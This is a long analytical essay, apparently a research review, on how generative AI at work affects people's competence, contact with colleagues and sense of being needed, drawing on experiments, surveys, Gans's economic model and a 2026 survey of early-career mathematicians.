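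The order may also affect quality. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive role early in creative work can make them less satisfied and their work worse, and that strong writers may suffer more from this than weak ones.

These findings raise doubts about the first piece of advice Wu's team gives employers, which is to let AI draft the outline of a performance review and have the manager add personal insights. Their experiments compared working with AI to working without it, so they did not test this advice. The studies of ownership suggest that the manager should instead write down what she thinks of her employee first, then use AI to help her express it.

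### Whether skills themselves decline

People can lose confidence while their skills stay intact, or lose skills without noticing. Finding out whether skills decline requires a test without AI.

*Designing Against Deskilling* reports that studies in several fields have found that people who practise with unrestricted AI help do worse on a later unaided test than people who practise without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help, and the researchers varied what each request cost. People asked for more help when it cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overstated what they could do alone. A manager who sees only a trainee's AI-assisted work could easily overestimate the trainee's skill in the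 same way.

People who reasoned more for themselves improved more. The researchers accounted for initial ability, but they randomised the cost of help, not how hard people thought. More motivated participants may have both thought harder and learned more.

When AI does the skilled part of a job, beginners may never learn the skill and experts may lose it. The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that helps to spot these growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards.

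*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists good reasons to be cautious about this result, alarming as it looks. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this kind of AI did not improve detection.

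The evidence that AI gets in the way of learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it erodes expertise. Even so, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) does not claim that AI is already harming learning on a large scale. Experiments repeatedly find that unaided ability stays flat or declines after AI help, but the result varies greatly with the tool's design. The paper also notes that existing statistics capture how people use their skills much better than whether they are acquiring new ones. For example, an agency can count the advertisements its trainee produced this month, but it has no record of what he would have learned by writing them himself.

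The trainee also has the most to gain from AI in the short run. Nikolova and colleagues cite several studies which found that, on fairly straightforward tasks, AI improves speed and quality most for less experienced and weaker workers. The copywriter learned to write before AI arrived, but the trainee can use it to produce work close to hers straight away, so he and the agency both have less reason to spend years on his training.

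### From half an hour to a career

Lee and colleagues' experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, and feelings can change a lot over a longer period. In 2023, Noy and Zhang gave some of 444 professionals access to ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks. Those with access reported higher job satisfaction and self-efficacy, but the effects seem to have been temporary, and the gain in satisfaction had disappeared after two weeks. Perhaps the unpleasant effects of AI fade as quickly.

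Noy and Zhang's result for self-efficacy also seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that copying lowered it. The two teams may have measured different things. Lee and colleagues asked people how confident they were of doing the task without AI, whereas Noy and Zhang's professionals may have been thinking of what they could do with it. A worker could become more confident in the first week of using AI and still be less sure of herself without it.

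The trainee may get used to pasting in answers and stop feeling bad about it, but each advertisement he doesn't write is still one fewer chance to learn. For a career, the results of the puzzle and learning experiments are therefore more worrying than the drop in satisfaction, even though the drop is more striking.

The setting also matters. Lee and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, so no client was waiting for the text. The participants also had no use for the time they saved by copying, whereas a manager who copies a routine email can spend that time on a problem she cares about. An experiment on a single task leaves out that benefit, which may be the main reason people copy.

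Evidence from actual jobs is more favourable to AI. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 360 employees in three waves for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*. Employees who used AI more reported better well-being at work, along with more meaningful work and greater engagement. The link was stronger where people and AI worked together well. But the employees were not randomly assigned to use AI, and people who already enjoy their work may be quicker to find good uses for AI.

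In a field experiment described by MIT Sloan, researchers randomly gave some of 250 employees at a Chinese technology consultancy access to ChatGPT. Supervisors rated those employees as more creative, but according to PsyPost's *AI boosts worker creativity only if they use specific thinking strategies*, only people who actively monitored their own thinking benefited. The ratings measure how good the ideas looked to others, not whether the employees felt more capable or could have done as well without ChatGPT.

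### Whether collaboration remains a real choice

Even if collaborating with AI preserves competence and copying harms it, workers can only collaborate if they have the time. Suppose an advertisement takes a copywriter three hours by hand, an hour and a half in collaboration with AI, and ten minutes if she copies the AI's draft and checks it. If the agency expects ten advertisements in a six-hour day, she has 36 minutes for each, which is too little time to collaborate on every one.

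This can happen even if the agency forbids nothing. Yin warns that companies may unintentionally encourage passive reliance when they ask employees to use AI to be as productive as possible. Many people already seem to work this way. In a Middlesex University survey of 1,923 people in the United States and Canada, about six in ten said that AI "did most of the thinking", according to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026).

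Employers have a selfish reason to prefer collaboration when it produces better work, as it sometimes does. Nikolova and colleagues cite a study in which consultants who blindly followed AI on tasks beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. The Chinese consultancy also gained only from employees who kept thinking. But these studies used weaker models than those of late 2026, and employers have this reason only while the AI's drafts have faults that workers can fix.

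Once an AI's draft is better than anything a copywriter would write herself, her changes may make it worse. People in a half-hour experiment can feel that a text is theirs without learning whether their edits improved it, but a copywriter at an agency sees the sales figures a few weeks later. If the unedited versions sell more, the feedback that used to build her confidence will undermine it, and her employer will be paying extra for edits that make the advertisements worse.

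She could move on to harder work. If AI handles single advertisements, she might plan whole campaigns, which she never had time for, and become good at that. People have often adapted to better tools this way, and it is the best reason to think that competence can survive. But it requires that there is harder work to do, that AI does not soon do that better too, and that she can learn it without the practice the easier work used to provide.

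The trainee is in a harder position because he needs the easier work to learn from. Software could slow him down with delays or prompts to think for himself, and Wu's team suggests alternating between tasks with and without AI. Either measure reduces the agency's output today. The agency has a reason to accept that loss if it expects to need someone later who can tell when the AI is wrong. Otherwise, the trainee will have to learn in his own time.

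## Relatedness: how AI changes contact with colleagues

When the trainee has AI write his opening lines, the copywriter also loses out, because the two of them talk less. He used to come to her desk with questions, such as how blunt an advertisement for hearing aids can be about age. Now he asks a chatbot and gets a decent answer in seconds. Neither of them chose this change, and he may not have noticed it. Nurses and waiters still meet patients and customers all day, but in an office like hers, most of the people she talks to may be colleagues.

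### What a request for help does

By asking her, the trainee showed that he thought she knew something useful and that he trusted her enough to reveal what he didn't know. Helping him also gave her a reason to ask him for a favour the following week. Such exchanges produce a feeling that psychologists call mattering. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) traces the idea to the sociologist Morris Rosenberg, who with Bonnie McCullough divided it into three parts in 1981: the sense that other people depend on us, that they think us important, and that they pay attention to us.

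Zach Mercurio, a leadership researcher, applied the idea to AI in *Harvard Business Review* in November 2026. According to SmarterArticles, he quotes a manager at a building materials company: "No one really asks me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot." The manager sometimes wondered what purpose he served.

Surveys can easily miss this kind of loss. Nikolova and Cnossen's questions about relatedness, for example, covered only the help and support that employees received. The manager no longer gives any, but if his colleagues support him as much as before, his answers to those questions would stay the same.

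Small requests to colleagues also tend to grow into larger exchanges. Smashing Magazine's *The "Bug-Free" Workforce* (2026) describes a two-minute chat that becomes twenty minutes at a whiteboard, and a quick question that reveals a basic misunderstanding. A routine review of someone's work can also turn into mentoring. If AI handles the initial request, the larger exchange doesn't happen.

People also learn who knows what by asking each other. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this shared knowledge a transactive memory system. The copywriter may have spent two years on pension advertisements. That experience only helps colleagues who know about it, and they are less likely to find out if they take their pension questions to a chatbot.

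But some of the lost contact was never very warm. In *AI can weaken relationships between people*, Downes (2026) recalls a manager suggesting that a colleague help him with some code. The colleague replied, "Just use Claude." People often lack the time or inclination to help, and a senior copywriter who is interrupted ten times a day may be relieved when the interruptions stop.

AI also answers questions that nobody would have taken to a colleague. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract at eleven at night, for example, might otherwise have guessed the answer. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in which the most common reason for turning to AI over a colleague was that it is available around the clock (42 percent), followed by speed and quality (30 percent).

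### The BetterUp and Stanford survey

The main evidence that people are asking each other less comes from a survey that Mercurio used. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States. SmarterArticles reports these results:

- 83 percent said AI takes the place of a teammate when they need quick information.
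- 37 percent said it takes the place of a routine conversation or check-in.
- 20 percent said they habitually go to AI rather than to their colleagues.
- 49 percent said teammates came to them less often because those teammates went to AI first.

More people can notice fewer requests (49 percent) than habitually go to AI (20 percent), because one person who stops asking may previously have asked several colleagues, and people who use AI only now and then also ask less. But the 49 percent were also guessing at the reason. A worker can tell that fewer people come to her desk, but she usually can't see whether they asked AI, found the answer in a document or had less to ask about.

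A much larger survey suggests that the habit is common outside the United States too. teaiops' *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* cites a 2025 KPMG and University of Melbourne survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which half of employees said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. The similarity to BetterUp's 49 percent is a coincidence, because BetterUp's figure is about being asked by colleagues rather than asking them.

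*AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) cites a *Harvard Business Review* article by BetterUp and Stanford, which also reported that trust and coordination were at least 20 percent lower when people turned to AI instead of a teammate. Werdmuller describes this as a drop that results from asking AI, but a one-time survey can't show that because it doesn't compare the same team before and after.

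Causation could easily run the other way. People who don't trust their colleagues have a good reason to ask a chatbot instead, and so do people in badly coordinated teams where nobody replies. According to the article itself, as Werdmuller quotes it, people have long avoided colleagues because they feared judgement or didn't want to impose.

Another of the survey's findings has the same problem. Among daily AI users, 71 percent rated their team as highly specialised, compared with 56 percent of infrequent users. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers thought this was a false impression people get from working with a tool that seems able to answer anything. But the reason may be that specialised teams, such as groups of software engineers, use AI more.

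BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the results, because a finding that AI damages teams helps it sell coaching for teams. BetterUp's *The case for conditions* argues that more use of AI improves performance only in a "high coaching culture", and cites the company's own unpublished survey of managers as evidence. The results on teams may still be right, and Stanford's involvement counts in their favour, but they need confirmation from someone who doesn't sell coaching.

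The survey's most useful number is still the 49 percent figure, a rough sign that many people notice less contact. It is weak evidence about whether people feel they matter, because a worker who gets fewer questions might feel useless or might be pleased to finish her own work by five.

### What people miss in an AI colleague

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe two studies that compare human and AI colleagues. An earlier study by Sadeghian's team found that working with a human tended to be more motivating and meaningful than working with an AI, whatever the task. In a study by Ossadnik and co-authors, people felt more supported by their organisation when help came from a coworker than when it came from AI. Help from AI made them feel no more supported than help from ordinary technology.

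An AI colleague may also affect how people treat each other. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nia Nixon and six colleagues had students spend about eighteen minutes in a shared text chat, discussing whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. In 16 of the 33 groups, one of the three members was an AI with the persona of a fellow student.

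The AI wrote more than anyone else in every group it joined but contributed the least new information. The two humans in each of these groups responded less to each other than students in groups without the AI did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and status. These effects were present from the start of the discussion.

Part of the cause may be that each student in a mixed group had one other student to talk to instead of two, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of adding an AI from the effect of removing a human. The researchers also used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A better one would probably have had more to contribute, but people might not have liked it any better. In the office videos with the talking flowerpot, the AI that left the team lead with nothing to decide was the competent one that spoke uninvited.

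People can lose recognition even when they work well with AI, if others assume that the machine did everything. In 24 interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, workers in information technology and healthcare expected AI to harm their social image for this reason. Waiters, cooks and other service workers instead expected working with AI to raise their status. All of them were imagining the future, and few of the service workers had used AI much.

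In *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) plan a more direct test, in which 900 people will design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT, then answer questions about autonomy, competence and relatedness. They predict that people who work with ChatGPT will feel less relatedness but will find that the team functions better, which could make the task more enjoyable.

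### Better moods at Procter & Gamble

An experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, is the best-known evidence that AI can provide some of what colleagues do. For the paper *The Cybernetic Teammate*, researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, during one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants worked on real problems from their own business units, and those with AI used a tool built on GPT-4.

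Before and after the task, participants rated their positive emotions (enthusiasm, energy and excitement) and negative emotions (anxiety, frustration and distress) from 1 to 7. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group's emotions changed compared with those of people who worked alone without AI.

| How people worked | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| In a pair, without AI | +0.27 | +0.14 |
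| Alone, with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| In a pair, with AI | +0.64 | −0.24 |

People who worked alone with AI ended the day in at least as good a mood as people who worked with a colleague but without AI. Adding a colleague raised positive emotions by 0.27 without AI and by 0.18 with it, so having a colleague still seems to have helped people who used AI, although the 0.18 difference is small enough to be due to chance.

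None of the six emotions is relatedness, and a person can feel excited without any contact with others. The researchers did not ask whether participants felt valued by their colleague. They also paired people for only one day, and the partners mostly didn't know each other. They acknowledge that these immediate reactions don't capture the relationships that develop in a lasting team.

Disappointment may explain some of the difference. Participants had enrolled in a company programme to learn about generative AI, and about half of them spent the day without it. The researchers took the first emotion ratings after assigning people to groups, so that those ratings would include any reaction to the assignment. This accounts for disappointment at the start but not for any that grew during the day. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the researchers' institute at Harvard, and one of the researchers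 had been a paid consultant for the company, although the researchers report full independence.

The results on quality may matter more for relatedness than the results on mood. Expert judges who did not know how each solution was produced rated the work of individuals with AI about as highly as that of pairs without it (0.37 and 0.24 standard deviations above individuals working alone without AI). Pairs with AI scored 0.39, hardly better than individuals with AI. An agency that saw these averages might stop pairing the copywriter with the art director, and she would then lose a colleague even if she had never preferred a chatbot to him.

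An employer who cares most about exceptional ideas has a reason to keep people working in pairs. About 15 percent of pairs with AI produced a solution in the top tenth, compared with about 8 percent of individuals with AI. This difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

### A firm where AI brought people together

In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram, Biemann and Puranam measured contact between colleagues over a longer period. They studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm and randomly chose which teams got an AI assistant supplied with the firm's knowledge. The other teams worked as usual.

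After three months, employees with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks of collaboration and knowledge sharing. They had more connections than employees without it and exchanged knowledge more often. This is the opposite of what happened to Mercurio's manager. Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, their study is better evidence of cause and effect than the BetterUp survey.

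Specialists gained the most contact. Their centrality as sources of knowledge increased more than that of generalists, who had a larger increase in completed projects. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, another version of the same paper, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff. The specialists' gain may be surprising, since an assistant with information about the firm's procedures could have made technical support less necessary.

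The reason for this is less certain. Both versions suggest that AI makes individuals more valuable as sources of knowledge. One adds that it frees up time for collaboration, and the other that it makes collaboration easier by translating between people with different expertise. For example, a salesman might learn enough from the assistant to see that a client's problem is unusual and know what to ask technical support. The experiment compared only teams with and without the assistant, so it did not test these explanations directly.

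A rise in centrality doesn't show whether the added contact is welcome, since a technician who gets twice as many questions may feel needed or harassed. Some of the gain may also be contact that colleagues in the other teams lost, if people with the assistant began to turn to each other instead.

### Sending people to a colleague or replacing the conversation

The most obvious difference between the technology firm and the building materials company is the tool. A general chatbot answers from what it learned outside the firm, so an employee may not go on to talk to a colleague. An assistant built on the firm's own knowledge draws on what colleagues have done, and its answers can direct the employee to them. If the trainee asks why a client dislikes humour, the agency's assistant could summarise the old correspondence, or it could add that the art director was at the meeting where the client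 lost his temper.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. The technology firm's experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so something other than the firm's own knowledge may have made the difference. Also, the survey measured trust, whereas the experiment measured connections. A better test would give two sets of teams the same assistant but have it name a suitable colleague for only one set.

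AI's effect on contact with colleagues also depends on how people use the time it saves. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports on an experiment that gave randomly chosen workers access to Microsoft's Copilot. They spent roughly a tenth less time in Outlook, the email and calendar program. Their time in meetings did not change noticeably, so the saved time didn't go there, though it could have gone into informal conversation. Even in the teams where Copilot was most common, only 37 percent of close coworkers had it on average, so the experiment could easily have missed effects on whole teams.

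The kind of question probably matters too. The copywriter loses little if the trainee asks AI for the word limit on a bus-stop poster, but she loses more if he stops asking her whether a joke is cruel, because that question calls on her judgement and might start an argument they both enjoy. It is mildly reassuring that, in the BetterUp survey, more than twice as many people said that AI replaced a teammate for quick information as for a routine conversation.

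Employers can influence some of this without changing the software. Werdmuller suggests that managers themselves ask for help in shared channels, where others can see it. He also recommends short meetings in which everyone says what they need help with. He would use AI to put people in touch with each other but never to stand between them.

An assistant refers the trainee to the art director because the art director has information it lacks. Once he has explained in writing why the client dislikes humour, the assistant can answer the next person by itself. Technical support staff at the European firm were still in demand after three months, but the assistant will need to pass on fewer questions to them as the firm adds more of their knowledge to it.

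## Being needed: work that a machine could also do

Once the agency's assistant can explain why the client dislikes humour, colleagues may still ask the art director, out of habit or because they like talking to him. But he knows they could have asked the assistant, so he might feel less needed even if nobody uses it. His case differs from those of the packer in the food factory, who lost control because a robot was running, and the trainee, who lost practice because he used AI.

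### Gans's model

Gans's *Replaceable but Employed* (July 2026, since revised) presents an economic model of this loss. Besides pay, workers in the model want to produce something useful and want their own performance to make a difference to the result. A machine that can do the task doesn't make the result less useful. But even if nobody ever uses the machine, it reduces the difference workers make, because their employer could now get the same result without them.

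In an invented example, a translator turns medicine leaflets into Polish for a hospital. If the work meant nothing to her, she would want 100 euros per leaflet. Knowing that patients can read the leaflets is worth 10 euros to her, and knowing that she made this possible is worth another 20, so she accepts 70.

Then a company releases software that translates leaflets as well as she does. Patients need the leaflets as much as before, so she keeps the 10. But they would now get them without her, so the 20 is gone and she wants 90 to do the same job.

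Suppose the software costs 80 per leaflet, including the time of someone who checks the doses. If the translator hadn't minded about the software, the hospital would have kept her at 70. Because she does mind, she now wants 90, so the hospital buys the software and she loses her job.

### How a developer can profit from a harmful invention

Before the release, translating a leaflet cost society 70, which is the 100 that the work costs the translator minus the 30 she gains in meaning. Afterwards it costs 80 in computing and checking, so society is 10 worse off per leaflet.

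The developer can still make money, because the hospital's only alternative is a translator who wants 90. The developer can therefore charge up to 90 for something that costs 80. At that price, the developer gains 10 and the hospital pays 20 more than it used to. The translator is no better or worse off, because in this illustration she was only just willing to work for 70 and has other work that is equally good for her. The hospital would be better off if nobody had invented the software, but refusing to buy it wouldn't help, since the translator now wants 90 either way.

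The result depends on how much the software costs to run. The table shows the change per leaflet compared with before the software, excluding development costs.

| Cost of software | Who translates | Hospital | Developer | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Software | −20 | +30 | +10 |
| 80 | Software | −20 | +10 | −10 |
| 95 | Translator | −20 | 0 | −20 |

Whenever the hospital buys, the developer earns 20 more than society gains, the same amount that making a difference was worth to the translator. The central result in Gans is that a developer sets its fee based on how its product compares with the human alternative that remains after the invention, so its income includes the value of the meaning that the invention removed. If several developers competed, the price would fall and the hospital would keep more of the money, but the last column would stay the same.

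The bottom row shows the art director's case. Nobody uses the software, but the hospital pays 20 more for the same leaflets, and the extra money only offsets the translator's loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost to people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

Gans's model also implies that development can favour the more meaningful, lower-paid task, even when automating another task would be better for society. Say the developer could automate the hospital's invoices instead, also at a cost of 80. The clerk who types them accepts 85 and doesn't care whether a machine could do the work, so her wage stays at 85. The developer would earn 5 per invoice, and society would gain 5. Automating the leaflets earns the developer 10 but costs society 10, so the developer chooses the leaflets.

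An earlier version of Gans's paper adds that a developer may profit from demonstrating a machine in public before selling it. In the illustration, a well-publicised demonstration would raise the translator's price from 70 to 90, making the hospital more willing to buy the machine. Unlike better software, publicity alone makes human work less attractive without improving the output.

However, an invention is both profitable and harmful only within a narrow range, from 70 to 90 in the illustration. Below 70, the software would have replaced the translator however she felt about it, and society gains from the switch. AI often costs far less than a person, even with checking included, and in those cases the lost meaning has little effect on who keeps a job. The model is more relevant to jobs that AI could do but where employers haven't adopted it, and there were a great many of these in early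 2026.

### When wages do not adjust

So far the translator has been able to ask for 90 and get it, but many people can't renegotiate their pay when a company releases a new product. In Gans, workers with existing contracts bear the loss, up to their rent, the difference between what they earn and the least they would accept.

Suppose the software is too expensive for the hospital to consider, and the translator has a contract at 85. She would have worked for 70, so her rent is 15. After the release she would need 90 to stay. She absorbs a loss of 15, and the hospital has to add 5 or she leaves. If her contract paid 95, she would absorb the whole 20 and stay. The hospital's costs wouldn't change, and its managers would have no reason to notice her loss.

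A developer that does sell to such a hospital can't capture the value of the lost meaning in its fee. The fee depends on what it would cost the hospital to use people instead, and the contract keeps that cost unchanged.

The prediction that pay will rise is probably the weakest part of the argument. The example assumes that the translator's other options stay the same, but software that translates leaflets also translates contracts and menus. If her other work also gets scarcer or loses its meaning, she may have to accept 70 for a job she likes less, and so bear the loss even without a contract.

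### Slogans labelled as AI work

All of this depends on people caring enough about whether a machine could do their work to act differently. The closest experimental test is the public health slogan study, which Nikolova and colleagues ran in early 2025 with 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people from nationally representative panels.

Participants read that many people drink too little water and that they would help choose a slogan for a campaign. They rated how meaningful this task was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was about 5. They then judged three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told a random half that AI marketing software had written them and the other half that a marketing professional had. Afterwards, participants rated the meaning of the task again, and at the end they could offer a slogan of their own.

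The AI label lowered task meaning by 0.07 standard deviations, or about 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. The effect is small and statistically significant only when the two countries are combined. Judging the slogans seems to have disappointed participants whoever they thought wrote them. Dutch participants who thought a professional wrote them rated the task 0.47 points lower afterwards than before, a much bigger drop than the label caused.

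The label had a clearer effect on what people did. About 26 percent of participants offered a slogan, and the AI label reduced this by 3.4 percentage points, or 13 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the Netherlands, where it was about 4.5 points. In the United States it was less than one point, but that estimate is imprecise. The true effect there could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 5, so the two countries may not differ.

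The experiment tests Gans's premise imperfectly, because his workers face a machine that can do their own task. The participants' task was to judge slogans, and nobody told them that AI could do that. The AI had supposedly written a slogan, and the label had a larger effect on slogan writing. The result for effort therefore supports the premise better than the result for meaning does.

The AI label also lowered participants' trust in the author's ability to write a good slogan by about 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and they rated the same slogans as slightly less creative and persuasive. Someone who thinks the software writes poor slogans has good reason to feel needed. Nikolova and colleagues had recognised beforehand that the label might make the task more meaningful for people who saw themselves as a check on the AI. The small average effect could hide some people who felt superfluous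 and others who felt more useful.

Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' own summary, suggests that small effects could add up if workers see AI output often. The effects could also fade as people get used to it, and an experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show which will happen.

In a study that Nikolova and colleagues describe, Abel and Johnson (2025) found the opposite effect on effort. They had 654 Americans read the beginning of a short story by GPT-4, and told some that a human had written it and others that ChatGPT had. Participants said how much they would pay, and how much text they would transcribe, to read the ending. Those who went on to the next stage transcribed text for one minute, and those who believed the author was ChatGPT transcribed about 19 percent more words.

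Nikolova and colleagues point out that this result covers only people who chose to continue, and they may have been unusually keen. That may not explain much of the result, because the label made no difference to how much people would pay for the ending. The kind of effort seems more important. Readers had to type out words to find out how the story ended, so believing that ChatGPT wrote it gave them no reason to feel that their typing was superfluous. People who offer a slogan, however, are doing what the AI has already done. Abel and Johnson's result is good evidence that AI doesn't make people lazy in general, but we can't learn much from it about whether they stop doing what AI can do.

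### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

Participants in the slogan experiment had no stake in writing slogans, and many doubted that AI was any good at it. Research mathematicians in autumn 2026, however, had spent years learning to prove theorems and could see AI doing it. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. Ten more AI results in mathematics and computer science followed in August, and an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, came in September. The mathematician Bryna Kra told a panel in November that her field had changed more in two months than in the previous century (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*).

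*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 early-career researchers. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and the majority worked in pure mathematics. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the percentages for several questions.

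| What the survey asked | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they felt "more or less motivated to work on research as a result of AI developments" | 77% less | 10% more |
| Whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months" | 70% decreased | 9% increased |
| Whether AI would "make it harder or easier for you to get a tenure-track job" (one that can become permanent) | 76% harder | 7% easier |
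| Whether those who use AI for research enjoy it | 55% no | 31% yes |

The results are lopsided, but the sample was not random. The three researchers, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked colleagues elsewhere to forward an online form to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and through group chats at conferences. People who were upset about AI probably had more reason to fill it in and pass it on. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against using it to make claims about what mathematicians in general believe.

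The career question also records only the direction of a change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 percent counts the same as one who has decided to leave. The 70 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that most young mathematicians will quit.

The form was open from 17 September to 8 October 2026. OpenAI released more than 700 AI solutions to open problems on 6 October, after almost everyone had answered, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), which describes grief and anger among mathematicians, appeared the day before OpenAI's release. Mathematicians may have become more discouraged since then or may have begun to adjust, but the loss of motivation began before the largest releases.

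### Lost meaning and fear about jobs

A graduate student might lose motivation because her proofs no longer seem to matter, or because she expects to be unemployed at 32. Gans's model describes only the first kind of loss. About three quarters of respondents reported less motivation, and about three quarters expected a harder job market. These could easily be the same people, but the published totals for each question don't show whether they are.

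The written answers help a little. Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of them, chosen at random. Some are about money. One respondent compares $2,000 of AI use for a professor with a $40,000-a-year postdoc grant, and expects university administrators to choose the cheaper option. Others describe pressure to keep up with colleagues who use AI. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article about the survey, reports that about 17 percent of respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription. Most respondents who use AI for research don't enjoy it, so many of those subscribers probably paid because they feared falling behind.

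Other answers are hard to explain as worries about employment. One person was less concerned about getting a permanent post than about what they would contribute once they had it. Another felt that AI had devalued papers they wrote before it arrived, because it could probably now prove many of the results from a single prompt. Those papers still count on a CV, but their author can feel the loss even if nobody runs the AI on them, as Gans's model describes.

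A third group of complaints is about losing competence, rather than about jobs or being needed. Several people said they understood less when AI supplied the proof, or that they had grown lazy about working through difficult papers. People can avoid these losses by not using AI, though that has drawbacks. Not using AI wouldn't stop someone from feeling that their old papers had lost value.

Some respondents had not lost anything. One had found it exciting to advance the field, but had never cared most about that and was happy to learn the answers however they were found. Another thought it inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then quit because AI does it better. In Gans's terms, these two placed almost no value on making a difference.

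They may have been less unusual than the motivation figures suggest. DeepTech reports that when the survey asked people what they liked best about mathematics, deep understanding and beauty both came ahead of solving problems. AI proofs don't make mathematics less beautiful and may give people more of it to understand. If most respondents care mainly about those things, fear about jobs must explain much of their lower motivation.

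DeepTech reports, however, that more than half of respondents, asked hypothetically, would no longer want a career in mathematics if their main creative task were explaining proofs that computers had already verified. The question assumes that such careers exist, which partly rules out fear of having no job at all as a reason. But some respondents doubted that anyone would pay for this work, which may have affected their answers.

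A cleaner test would survey people with secure jobs. If tenured professors have lost as much motivation as postdocs, unemployment can't be the main reason. Hagen (2026) began something like this on 24 October with *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, which included questions about people's place in the research community and the economy as well as about AI. He did not intend it as a rigorous survey, so it could only suggest an answer.

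Universities also seem a poor fit for the version of Gans's model in which wages adjust. They are unlikely to raise graduate students' pay to make up for proving theorems becoming less meaningful. If pay is fixed, students bear the loss until it uses up their economic rent, and then they leave. The fixed-pay version therefore predicts that more students will consider leaving, though a shrinking job market would have the same effect.

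The companies that released the proofs had little to gain from replacing number theorists, who are few and not very expensive. Brandenberger and colleagues think the companies used mathematics as a benchmark to measure and display what their models can do. If so, the mathematicians' loss resembles the case in the bottom row of the hospital table, where a machine harms people nobody is trying to replace.

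### Replaceable by a person or by a machine

Most workers were replaceable long before AI. If a copywriter resigned, her agency would fill the job within a month or two, and the campaigns would go ahead. She can know this and still find her work worthwhile. If making a difference depended on being irreplaceable, hardly anyone would ever have had meaningful work.

This is a serious objection to Gans's premise, but a machine might differ from a human replacement for a few reasons. One is that a human replacement has to be drawn away from other work. If the translator leaves, the hospital hires another one, whose previous client then has to look for someone else. Eventually a leaflet stays in the original language, or someone pays more to have it in Polish. The translator therefore made a difference to the total supply of translation, even if she made none to that hospital. Software can translate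 for every hospital at once, so if she leaves, no leaflet goes untranslated anywhere.

Human rivals also have limited time, so a mathematician could once choose a problem that interested nobody else and be fairly confident that it would still be open in two years. According to Chu, companies now deploy thousands of AI agents on a single problem. One survey respondent worked only on problems they had come up with themselves, and still feared that someone would solve them with one prompt.

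The copywriter is one of a fairly small number of people who write well, even if another copywriter could do her job. Once anyone can get the same ability from AI for a few euros, it no longer sets her apart, and people may stop admiring it. She may be losing status more than meaning, and the two are hard to tell apart in a survey.

The slogan experiment offers some direct evidence, because neither group was strictly needed. Participants knew that three slogans had already been written, by a person in one group and by a machine in the other. 13 percent fewer people offered a slogan when the substitute was a machine. This gives some support to the idea that machine substitutes affect people differently from human ones, although the evidence comes mostly from the Dutch half of the sample.

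On a rival philosophical account, being replaceable hardly matters to whether work is meaningful. Parmer (2023), in *Meaningful Work and Achievement in Increasingly Automated Workplaces*, discusses achievementism, the view that work is especially meaningful when it leads to achievements that are to the worker's credit. On this view, a student who finds a difficult proof by herself deserves credit for it, even if a colleague or a computer could have found it too.

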